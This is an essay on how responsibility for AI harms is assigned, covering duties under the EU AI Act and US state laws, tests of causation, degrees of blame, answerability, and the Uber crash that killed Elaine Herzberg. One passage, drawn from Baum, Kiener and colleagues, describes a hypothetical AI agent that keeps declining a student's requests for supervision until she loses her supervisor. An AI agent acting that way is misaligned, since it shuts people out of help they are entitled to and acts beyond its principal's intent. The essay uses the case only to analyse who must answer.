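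Suppose the patient needs the drug at three in the morning, no interpreter answers and he is too confused to show her anything. The doctor would then have no way to make the instructions reliable, and it would be unfair to say she owed him a correct translation. She would still owe him whatever she could manage, perhaps a drawing of the tablets and a visit after breakfast. Dignum's claim therefore needs a limit. People who delegate keep the duty to supervise, but they cannot owe a result they have no means of securing. The doctor's duty alone does not settle whether she deserves blame for the bleeding.

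People can also take on a responsibility before they have the means to fulfil it. Van de Poel and Sand describe a woman who worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. Nobody could fairly assign her responsibility for making the roads safe, because she has no power over speed limits or traffic lights. But she may take it on herself, provided she can reasonably expect to gain some control if she tries. She then also has an obligation to gain that control, for example by standing for the city council.

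A company is in a similar position if it promises to keep a powerful AI system safe without yet knowing how to check all of the system's work. The promise commits it to developing better checks, and it should not make that promise without a reasonable prospect of doing so. The company is also less free than the woman to decline. Van de Poel and Sand think taking on a new responsibility can even be obligatory, depending on how serious the situation is, whether someone is uniquely able to deal with it and how closely they are connected to it. A developer that has built a dangerous system, and understands it better than anyone else, will find it hard to argue that someone else should take responsibility for it.

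### What developers owe once the software is in use

The doctor chose to use the translation system, but a clerk at the supermarket chain may have had no choice about the software. Each Monday she opens a list of twenty names. She cannot see the 3,000 CVs behind it or add a name. She did not delegate anything, so under Dignum's rule, the duty belongs to the chain that decided to use the software.

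In *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2017), the business ethicist Kirsten Martin argues that the developer also has a responsibility, which continues while customers are using the product. Developers often present algorithms as neutral tools whose effects depend on the user, but Martin calls them "value-laden" because they have moral consequences, support or undermine ethical principles, and strengthen or weaken people's rights. Algorithms also help to determine who does what in a decision. The developer designed both the algorithm's values and this division of roles, so Martin holds it responsible for both. If it designed the algorithm so that individuals could not take responsibility within the decision, it should answer for the ethical consequences of the algorithm's use.

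The developer of the clerk's software therefore has a duty that it cannot pass on to her. The argument is strongest for features that the customer cannot change. If the developer had supplied a screen for reviewing rejected applicants and the chain had switched it off to save time, the chain would have to answer for the clerk's lack of any real say.

Martin's rule could also encourage token gestures. A developer might add an "approve" button to the list and claim that the clerk makes the decision. If she has four seconds for each name and has never seen a CV, the button gives her a duty she has no means of fulfilling. We therefore need a way to tell whether a duty has gone to the right person.

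### Four criteria for a well-assigned duty

Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable, and compatible with the holder's other tasks and duties. Each criterion rules out a kind of badly assigned duty that is familiar in engineering.

Tigard's example of a duty, a developer's responsibility to design an algorithm that produces fair outcomes, is unclear. For the CV software, "fair" might mean that older and younger applicants reach the interview at the same rate, or that equally qualified applicants have the same chance whatever their age. If the two age groups differ in qualifications, an engineer may be unable to satisfy both demands, and the duty as stated doesn't specify which one to drop.

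A duty can be clear but unsuited to its context. Porter and colleagues mention a designer whose system only has to tolerate extreme cold. Requiring that designer to also make it work in a desert would take time away from the hazards that could hurt someone.

Their example of an unachievable duty comes from self-driving cars. Some arrangements require the person behind the wheel to take over the instant the system prompts them, but people often don't have enough time to do so effectively. The clerk, who has four seconds, also has too little time.

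An engineer's responsibilities conflict when her manager makes her responsible for delivering a product by a fixed date and the product is not yet acceptably safe. She can meet the deadline only by failing in her moral and legal duties. An employer who makes her responsible for both the deadline and safety has in effect left her to decide which instruction to disobey, and she may well obey the one whose breach her manager would notice first.

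These are criteria for judging an assignment of responsibility, and an assignment that fails one of them can still create a duty. For example, a badly drafted law binds people until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. Moral duties seem different, at least on achievability, because van de Poel and Sand's conditions imply that we cannot fairly assign someone a responsibility they have no means of fulfilling.

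Unachievable duties tend to fall on whoever works closest to the system, such as the clinicians, safety drivers and remote operators that Porter and colleagues mention. A hospital may expect a doctor to catch every bad recommendation from a diagnostic tool while encouraging staff to defer to it. Porter's team cites a proposal by Lawton and colleagues that health services should, for now, use only tools that present information without making recommendations. Lawton's team was mainly worried about who would be liable for mistakes, but the proposal would also give doctors a task they can perform.

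### "We all have different responsibilities"

Tigard calls such statements trivial, echoing Dignum's remark, which he has quoted, that researchers, developers, manufacturers, providers, policymakers and users "all have different responsibilities". He concludes that responsibility must be more than having duties.

The remark comes from Dignum's preface, where she adds that everyone also has a right and a duty to join in discussing what AI should be for. The preface ends with "We are all responsible for Responsible AI." Tigard's complaint is fair as far as these sentences go, because nobody can be caught neglecting a duty that belongs to everybody and has no definite content. But Dignum raises a problem that is not trivial when she asks in her introduction who is responsible if a bank refuses a mortgage on the basis of an AI system's results. She lists the developer, the suppliers of the data,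 the makers of the sensors that collected it, the legislator who allowed such uses and the user who accepted the result, and she says that distributing responsibility among them correctly is not simple.

The triviality comes from leaving the places in van de Poel's formula empty. "Everyone who works in a hospital has different responsibilities" is trivial in the same way. "The night pharmacist must check every morphine dose against the patient's chart before it leaves the pharmacy" is not trivial, because it specifies who has the duty and what she must do, and makes clear that she owes this to the patient. We can tell whether she did it last night. Someone could also dispute the requirement, perhaps because one pharmacist can't check so many doses, whereas nobody would bother to dispute the sentence about everyone.

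Tigard could reply that even with a complete list of duties, we would need the descriptive sense to know how to respond when someone fails in one. That is true, but duties are also useful before anything goes wrong, because the pharmacist knows from hers what to do tonight, even if no one ever investigates her work.

### Duties in current law

Legislators have started to specify who has which responsibilities for AI. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, assigns many of its duties to "providers" and "deployers". It defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional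 purposes (quoted by the German engineering association VDE). Neither definition covers AI systems, so an AI system cannot hold these duties itself.

The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, includes software that sorts CVs for recruitment among its examples. The software's provider will have to manage risks continuously, use relevant and representative data, write technical documentation and make the system keep logs, according to *Obligations on providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The supermarket chain, as deployer, will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*.

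That last duty would help the clerk. Her employer could not simply name her as the overseer, because she has neither the authority to change the list nor the information to judge it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume that this is enough. Such a chart can show who holds the duty without showing that they can fulfil it.

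Most duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025.

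American states have moved faster in some respects. The news service The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most capable ("frontier") models.

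| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Support the development of AI literacy among their staff | Since February 2025; weaker wording since July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions for use; assign oversight to competent people | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
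| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an annual independent audit | Audits from 2028 |

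None of these duties is trivial, since each has a definite holder and a company could fail to meet it. The American laws also fit quite well with Goodin's account of seeing to something. A published safety framework describes the process a developer intends to use to prevent harm, and an annual audit can check whether the developer still follows it.

The literacy duty shows how a change of verb can weaken a duty while its holder stays the same. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to "support the development" of it, and do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. An inspector could previously ask whether the staff knew enough, but now a company that has offered a course can probably say that it has done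 its part, even if the staff learned little.

The content of other duties remains unsettled because the Act leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to have complied. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In Porter and colleagues' terms, legislators had assigned the duties before anyone had stated them clearly enough.

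### The duty to report an incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national regulator (the market surveillance authority) of the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 73* adds that providers must report deaths and widespread infringements immediately, and that they must also investigate the incident and assess the risk. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect until the rules that classify them apply.

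It is clear who holds this duty and what it requires, but less clear whom it benefits. The report goes to a regulator, while the duty protects people the system has hurt or might hurt next. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system, which mainly serves future users, as one of the duty's purposes. An injured patient benefits only indirectly, if the regulator acts on what it learns.

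The draft guidance also says that the duty establishes "clear accountability" for providers. The duty does this because a duty to report is a duty to answer. Like any duty in the possessive sense, the provider has it before anything goes wrong. But the provider can fulfil it only after an incident, by telling someone entitled to an answer what its system did. Giving that answer is one of the responses that make up responsibility in the descriptive sense. Dignum, quoted by Tigard, defines responsibility itself as "the duty to answer for one's actions". This definition fits incident reporting very well, but it is too narrow in general, since the night pharmacist has a duty to check the doses and not merely to explain afterwards why she didn't.

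A provider can have a duty to answer without having done anything wrong. A reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm is enough to require a report, even though nobody may yet know whether the fault lay with the software, the hospital that used it or no one. A provider meets this duty by reporting a death promptly, whether or not it later proves to be at fault. If it suspects its system and says nothing for a month, it has failed in its duty even if investigators eventually trace the death to something else.

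## Being responsible for what happened: the descriptive sense

When a company reports that its AI system has hurt someone, it tells the regulator what happened but not who is responsible. Tigard thinks that to settle this we have to answer three smaller questions: what the person is responsible for, in what ways, and why that person is the one responsible.

He applies them to a "Developer X", who has a duty to design an algorithm that produces fair outcomes but whose algorithm turns out to be biased. Suppose X is an engineer who worked on the supermarket chain's CV software, which marks older applicants down. X is then responsible for the unfair ranking, in the sense that the applicants can fittingly demand an explanation. They turn to X rather than to the clerk who reads the list because X knows how the software came to work this way. The answers vary by party. The company or its chief executive,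 for instance, might deserve a financial penalty that X does not.

In this example, Tigard describes X as "responsible for ensuring fairness in algorithmic design", but that phrase states a duty, which X would have even if the ranking had been perfectly fair. In the descriptive sense, X is responsible for something that has already happened.

X must also have played some part in producing the ranking, because knowledge alone can't fully explain why X is the one asked. An outside auditor who has examined the software in detail may understand its bias better than X does, but she has no conduct of her own to explain. Kiener (2024) makes a similar contrast in *AI and Responsibility* between someone who must answer for a harm and an eyewitness, who only gives a detached report.

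"In what ways" is the hardest of Tigard's questions, because the descriptive sense covers several relations between a person and an outcome. X may have caused the unfair ranking. The ranking may be X's own doing. X may owe the applicants an answer for it, deserve blame for it or be legally liable for it. Each relation has its own conditions, and X can meet the conditions for some relations without meeting those for the rest.

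### Causing an outcome

Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened "but for" the thing in question. If the software would have ranked older applicants fairly without their graduation dates, then X's decision to include the dates was a cause of the unfairness. But this test fails when an outcome has more causes than were necessary to produce it.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a real case of this kind. A drunk barrister fired a shotgun from the windows of his London house and, after a five-hour siege, aimed a gun at the police. Three marksmen shot him, wounding his brain, heart and liver, and any one of these wounds could have killed him. If one marksman had held his fire, the barrister would still have died, so the but-for test wrongly implies that none of the three shots was a cause of his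 death.

A better test goes back to Hart and his co-author Tony Honoré. The American legal scholar Richard Wright named it NESS in 1985, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Something is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. To test the first marksman's shot, we put it in a set with background conditions such as the barrister's position at the window, and leave out the other two shots. This set is enough to kill him, but it wouldn't be without the first shot. The first shot was therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other two.

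Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, show that the test also works when no contribution would have been enough by itself. Suppose three people vote for a harmful proposal that needs only two votes. No single vote was necessary or sufficient for the proposal to pass, but each was a necessary part of a sufficient pair, so all three votes were causes.

A cause must also have taken full effect. In another of their examples, a woman drinks a lethal poison, but someone cuts off her head with an axe before the poison works. Only the axe caused her death, although the poison would certainly have killed her. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) points out that Wright's fuller version also lets a cause work through a chain of steps. This matters for software, where X's choice of inputs changes a score, the score changes the list, and the list determines whom the clerk invites.

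Many things count as causes under the NESS test. The causes of an older applicant's rejection probably include X's choice of inputs, a manager's decision to skip a test, the chain's decision to buy the software and the applicant's own decision to apply. Porter and colleagues adopt the test partly because it lets investigators establish that someone was *a* cause without arguing about who was *the* cause.

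In conversation, people usually pick out one cause, and they often pick whatever broke a rule. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a seat belt that fails in a fatal crash. If the belt was weaker than the law requires, we may well call it a cause of the death, but if it met the standard, we blame the circumstances of the crash. Halpern lets such norms influence judgments about causes. Wright and Puppe want lawyers to use causal words only for causation and to discuss separately how far someone should answer for the consequences. Their advice seems safer for accident investigators, who may blame an operator without arguing for it when they call the operator's inattention "the cause".

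NHS England has advised people who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because readers associate it with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues reply that being a cause of an incident is never enough to make someone blameworthy or liable, so investigators can look for causes without accusing anyone.

The siege supports them. The marksmen caused the barrister's death, but the inquest jury found that they had fired lawfully. The jury also criticised the police for an inadequate command structure and for giving too little weight to his drunkenness, but decided that these failings had not contributed to his death.

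### Measuring someone's part in an outcome

The NESS test gives a yes or a no. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure how much a person contributed. Someone who was not a cause of an outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. For anyone who was a cause,

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's choice. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any of the remaining six votes became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, and each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

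Suppose that a committee of five decides by majority to release an AI model, and the release leads to harm. If the vote was 5–0, any one member's vote would have been decisive only if exactly two of the other four had voted against release, so *k* is 2 and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If the vote was 3–2, each vote for release was already decisive because the other four votes were evenly split. For the three members who approved, *k* is therefore 0 and the degree is 1.

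| Vote to release | Changes needed (*k*) | Each approver | Each dissenter | Total for the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 | None | 5/3 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3–2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

This number measures how close a person's choice came to deciding the outcome. One could call it the person's causal share, but the shares do not add up to one.

Degrees of responsibility don't measure blame. Suppose three members of a committee vote to release a model they know to be dangerous, while two object. Each of the three has a degree of 1. If the two objectors also vote for release, the degree of each of the original three drops to 1/3, although they have done the same thing for the same reasons. They are hardly less to blame because others joined them. The degree also doesn't reflect differences in how members behaved. After a unanimous vote, a member who hid the results of a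 failed safety test has the same degree as the colleagues she deceived.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which takes account of what a person believed. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility the person would have in each situation they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. They know that only one rifle holds live bullets, but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

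Suppose a committee member expects a unanimous vote and thinks there is one chance in ten that the model has a flaw that will cause harm. Her degree of blame for the harm is 1/10 × 1/3, or 1/30. Had she read the test report on her desk, she would have put the chance at nine in ten, and the result would have been 3/10. The formula does not settle which figure to use. Halpern describes a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous to people with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know about the danger, his degree of blame is 0, but a lawyer could argue that he should have known and that we should calculate his blame as if he had. To choose between the figures, we need to know what the doctor had a duty to find out.

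Even this second number leaves out much of what people mean by blame. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately exclude intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which seem necessary for moral judgment. A member who wants the model to do harm can therefore score the same as one who votes for it reluctantly. Halpern also calls the basic measure "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions other versions, including 1/2^*k*, which would give each member 1/4 after a 5–0 vote.

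The formula captures part of how people judge one another. Lagnado and colleagues find that people consider both how close someone came to making a difference and how important that person's contribution seemed beforehand. On a release committee, the head of safety would probably seem more important than a colleague from marketing, even though their votes count equally. If so, people judge someone's part in what happened partly by what they expected of that person beforehand.

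### When an outcome is someone's own doing

An outcome is attributable to people when it is their own doing, rather than something they merely set off. Porter and colleagues give three conditions for this. The person must have been a cause of the outcome. They must have had control, meaning they could in practice have chosen not to be a cause of it, for instance because nobody was forcing them. And they must have known enough that they could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The person in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion, fails the last condition.

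The word "reasonably" means that X cannot avoid meeting the knowledge condition by never running the test that would have revealed the bias. But X would not meet the condition if a supplier had falsified the training data and X had no way of telling.

Machine learning makes the knowledge condition harder to apply because developers do not fully specify how a system reaches its results. X may have been unable to predict that the software would rank a particular 58-year-old woman 412th. But X could probably foresee that software trained on a company's past hiring decisions might repeat old prejudices against people her age. Whether X meets the knowledge condition therefore depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. A developer who wants to escape responsibility will prefer the precise description, but the applicants are complaining about the general pattern.

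The control condition, as Porter and colleagues define it, requires that an agent could have avoided being among the causes of the outcome. It is also often misread as requiring that the agent could have prevented the outcome. Suppose the chief executive had secretly decided to release the model however the committee voted, but never had to step in because the committee approved it. The members could not have prevented the release, but they could have avoided being among its causes by voting against it. A company that releases a dangerous product cannot escape this condition by pointing out that a competitor was about to release a similar one. Kiener likewise holds that a backup that is never used is not a cause, even if it guaranteed the outcome.

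The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible even if they could not have acted differently. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and can interfere with Jones's thinking to make sure he does it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones seems responsible although he had no alternative. Critics reply that if Black could not predict Jones's decision with certainty, Jones may have had an alternative. But the example suggests that we should look at why people acted as they did, and not only at what else they could have done.

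Something can be attributable to people who don't deserve blame for it. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life meets all three conditions for being responsible for the loss of the leg. She would deserve blame only if she had also fallen short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people can expect from one another. Porter and colleagues make this a further condition for "moral accountability", their term for blameworthiness.

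Some philosophers think blame requires still more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, raised him to be the same. JoJo imprisons and tortures people because he wants to, and he is happy to have those desires. His acts express his own values, but Wolf doubts it is fair to hold him responsible for them, since his upbringing left him unable to see that they are wrong. Other philosophers, known as attributionists, think he is blameworthy as long as his acts reflect his judgments. Both sides can agree that the acts are JoJo's own, so their dispute is a good reason to have separate words for attributability and blameworthiness.

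### Having to answer without being to blame

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver was careful and could not have foreseen the accident, so he does not deserve blame. Under Porter and colleagues' conditions, the death is not even attributable to him. Should he still have to answer to the child's parents?

Kiener thinks so. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty beforehand to guard against harm of that kind. This driver, like every driver, had a duty to guard against collisions. Kiener calls this "strict" answerability because it does not depend on fault. The answer may be short and doesn't need to include a technical explanation of the accident. The driver could tell the parents that he was watching the road and braked at once but couldn't stop in time, and that he is sorry.

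The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the lorry driver made no decision that he ought to reconsider. Kiener replies with the legal philosopher John Gardner's argument that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. If a father promises his children a day at the beach but cannot take them, he should take them the next day, or at least apologise. Likewise, the driver's reasons for protecting pedestrians still apply after he has hit one, so he must now do the next best thing. If he told the parents that the death was simply bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them.

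Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. One could say that kindness, not responsibility, is the reason the driver should speak to the parents. But the parents would not feel entitled to demand an account from an equally kind passer-by who saw the accident, as they could from the driver. This difference gives Kiener's view some support.

His conditions also give a better reason for asking Developer X. X helped cause the unfair ranking and had a duty to guard against it, neither of which is true of the auditor. X would therefore owe the applicants an answer even if the bias were nobody's fault.

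In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) have since applied this idea to AI agents, which carry out many steps without asking permission for each. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't review every message, so she sets the agent's priorities and limits in advance and inspects its records afterwards. The agent treats a student's requests for supervision as unimportant and keeps declining them, until the student has effectively lost her supervisor.

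The student can demand an answer from the head of the group. She can offer a *justification*, arguing that the agent did nothing wrong because her other commitments were more urgent. Or she can offer an *excuse*, admitting that it was wrong to turn the student away but saying that she could not reasonably have noticed the gap in her instructions. Either reply, if true, protects her from blame, which she may well deserve if she has neither. She might also deny that the agent declined the requests, or argue that supervising this student was never part of her role. But she cannot refuse to answer just because nobody can reconstruct the agent's reasoning, since the student's right to ask does not depend on whether a technical explanation exists.

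Baum and colleagues use the same approach to decide who should answer. If the head of the group wrote careless instructions or never looked at the records, she must answer and is probably to blame. If her instructions were sound but the software failed to follow them, the company that provided it must answer. Both may have to answer for the same harm, and each then owes a full answer.

Kiener illustrates this with a self-driving car. Its engineer, Carol, designed it to speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Its owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Carol must still explain the software and Dan must still explain the tyres. Similarly, all five members of the release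 committee must answer fully for a 5–0 vote, rather than each giving a third of an answer. Kiener allows that a larger contribution may create a stronger obligation to answer and a reason to ask that person first.

Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap where nobody is responsible. This may not comfort someone injured by a self-driving car. Engineers, testers, regulators, designers and consultants might all owe her an explanation, and she could spend years getting them. Baum and colleagues consider this a manageable problem of deciding whom to ask first, but they don't solve it. Organisations may also learn to offer polite explanations because they cost less than changing anything. The distinction between answering for harm and being to blame for it helps only if someone checks whether the justification or excuse is true.

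### Legal liability

Liability depends on the jurisdiction. Porter and colleagues outline the rules in common-law countries, such as England, the United States and India. A crime generally requires both prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, recklessness or knowledge, although some regulatory offences require no particular state of mind.

People who want compensation often rely on the law of negligence, which has four elements. The doctor who gave her Georgian patient a mistranslated prescription can serve as an example:

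- She owed the patient a duty of care.
- She breached it, if a reasonable doctor would have had the translation checked.
- The breach caused his overdose.
- Internal bleeding is the kind of harm that the duty exists to prevent.

Because of the last element, people are not liable for every harm their carelessness causes. Suppose lightning had struck the ambulance on the way to hospital and burned the patient. He was in the ambulance only because of the overdose, so the mistranslation would have been a cause of his burns too. But the risk of lightning is not what makes it careless to hand over an unchecked translation, so whoever handed it over would not be liable for the burns.

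Under strict product liability, an injured person generally has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. This helps patients considerably when the product is an AI system, because they can rarely find out how the developer trained and tested it. A maker that proves it took every reasonable precaution would avoid blame but is still liable. Kiener uses this difference to separate strict answerability from strict liability. People who are strictly answerable can avoid blame by explaining the care they took, whereas a strictly liable company must pay compensation however careful it was, but can do so without explaining anything.

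Porter and colleagues set out which kinds of responsibility are necessary for which others. The table below follows their scheme but uses "blameworthiness" where they use "moral accountability".

| Necessary condition | What it is necessary for |
|---|---|
| Being a cause | Attributability and liability |
| Having a legal duty | Liability |
| Being subject to a moral duty or standard | Blameworthiness |
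| Attributability | Blameworthiness |

None of these conditions is sufficient. A person who had a duty to prevent an accident, or whose action was among its causes, might be liable or to blame, but not necessarily.

The law does not always follow this scheme. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer's own conduct played no part in it. Wright and Puppe mention a more striking exception, a 1989 New York case about the drug DES. The claimants could not show which manufacturer's product had harmed them, so the court made manufacturers pay in proportion to their share of the market. Even a manufacturer that could prove its product had not harmed a particular claimant had to pay. The court accepted this rough justice because many injured people would otherwise have received nothing. Legislators might one day make the same choice for harms that nobody can trace to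 a particular AI system, but they would then be deciding who should pay without establishing who caused the harm.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

In 2018, one of Uber's automated test vehicles killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was on board to supervise the vehicle and take control if necessary. Porter and colleagues say that the driver had certainly been negligent, but that engineering failures were also well documented. Uber had not built or deployed enough systems in the vehicle to reduce the risk, which contributed to the crash. Porter and colleagues also point to a poor safety culture and a failure to employ engineers with appropriate knowledge of safety.

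Both the driver's negligence and the missing safeguards therefore seem to pass the NESS test. If either an attentive driver or better safeguards would have saved Herzberg's life, her death depended on each failure, and Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a degree of responsibility of 1.

Only the safety driver was held criminally liable for the crash. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber's self-driving division, Uber ATG, faced no charges.

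Her plea settled whether she was guilty of that offence, but it did not show that she was the only cause of Herzberg's death or the only person to blame for it. The absence of charges against the company doesn't show that it was blameless either. Criminal liability requires particular conduct and usually a guilty state of mind, which can be hard to find in a large organisation where many people have each contributed a small part of a bad decision.

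The driver could explain what she was doing in the moments before the crash, but not why the vehicle lacked better safeguards or why the company had hired too few people who understood safety. Only Uber's engineers and managers could explain that, so a guilty plea from the driver could not replace their explanations. On Kiener's account, they owed those explanations whether or not anyone charged them, because their decisions helped to cause the death and they had a duty to guard against such accidents.

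Porter and colleagues use the case to illustrate two related dangers. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame for the failure of a larger system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision, except that the person protects an organisation rather than the people inside a car. It is usually the person nearest to the machine, because observers can easily see that she failed to step in. A *liability sink* is a person who absorbs the legal consequences, often because the nearest operator is the easiest one to sue.

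Neither term implies that the operator is innocent. If responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among people, Uber's failures do not reduce the driver's negligence, and it would be a mistake to excuse her merely because others were also at fault. The better complaint is that only she faced a criminal penalty.

But an employer can make an operator less blameworthy by giving her a job that few people could do well. Baum and colleagues note that people find it hard to keep monitoring an automated system, because their attention drifts and they grow used to anomalies. A company that relies on one person's unbroken attention for hours should expect that attention to lapse sometimes. If the job left a driver with little real control, she would be less to blame because of her own situation, not because someone else shared the blame.

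Doctors face a similar risk when they use AI to help them choose treatments. Lawton's team proposed limiting tools that make recommendations until legislators had revised product liability for AI. A strict rule that clearly covered such tools would give an injured patient someone to sue other than the doctor. It would do less about the moral crumple zone, because the patient's family would still have met the doctor and not the people who built the software.

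## Whether three senses are the right division

Elaine Herzberg's death is hard to describe without separate words for causing it, answering for it, deserving blame for it and being liable for it. Tigard puts all four under the descriptive sense. Other writers distinguish as many as nine senses of responsibility, and some leave out praise, which Tigard counts as a separate sense. Comparing their lists with his is a good way to test whether his division is right.

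### Six other lists

Most later lists build on Hart's four senses. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2010) expanded them to six. Van de Poel proposed nine in 2011, and Structure magazine's *Risk and Responsibility* reproduces them for structural engineers with an example sentence for each. Michael Davis, a philosopher who writes about engineering, also counts at least nine. He wanted to show that engineers cannot escape responsibility by blaming "technology" or "the organization". Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses.

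The Edinburgh Declaration distinguishes five types of responsibility. According to RAi UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*, it records the common ground that four British research teams, working in fields from robotics to law, found when they met on 10 July 2023. Devitt, who writes about responsibility for civilian deaths in war, lists the five types with a question for each. The question for virtue is how trustworthy "this person or organisation" is, so even in a declaration about "responsible AI", the word "responsible", when used as praise, applies to people and organisations.

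The table sorts each list's entries under Tigard's three senses. It uses "answerability" where van de Poel and Davis write "accountability".

| List | Normative (praise) | Possessive (duty) | Descriptive (answering for what happened) | Fits badly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart (4) | No separate entry | Role | Liability, legal and moral | Cause; capacity |
| Vincent (6) | Virtue | Role | Outcome; liability | Cause; capacity |
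| Van de Poel (9) | Virtue | Role; obligation | Answerability; blameworthiness; liability | Cause; capacity; authority |
| Davis (9) | None | Tasks | Faulty cause; good cause; answerability; liability | Simple cause; competency; office; power |
| Porter and colleagues (4) | Discussed, but not one of the four | Role | Legal liability; moral responsibility | Cause |
| Edinburgh Declaration (5) | Virtue | Role | Moral; legal | Cause |

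Every list includes cause, which fits badly into Tigard's scheme. He describes a responsible party in the descriptive sense as the source or cause of what happened, but his definition also requires some relevant capacity. Van de Poel's example, "The earthquake was responsible for killing 100 people", is ordinary English, but an earthquake has no such capacity, and the sentence doesn't fit the other two senses either.

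Authority is also hard to fit into the three senses. The superintendent who is "responsible for the construction project" is in charge of it. Being in charge usually comes with duties, but the power to decide is not itself a duty.

Some uses are missing even from the long lists. For example, "responsible" can describe a function, as when people say that the heart is responsible for pumping blood, or a software engineer writes that one module is responsible for detecting obstacles. Davis knew of this use and left it out because it would only have complicated his argument. He doesn't regard his list as exhaustive, and the other lists probably aren't exhaustive either.

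### Whether praise is a separate sense

Every list has an entry for duties, but those of Hart, Davis and Porter's team have no separate entry for praise. Hart discussed the use of "responsible" as praise under role-responsibility, and explained a responsible person as someone disposed to take their duties seriously. Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, thinks Hart should have made this a separate sense, because the word works differently when people use it as praise.

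A parent can be legally responsible for sending a child to school, but nobody compliments someone on being "a legally responsible parent". "Irresponsible" is the opposite of "responsible" only when "responsible" is used as praise. People must have duties to be irresponsible, so having duties cannot be a weak form of the quality being praised.

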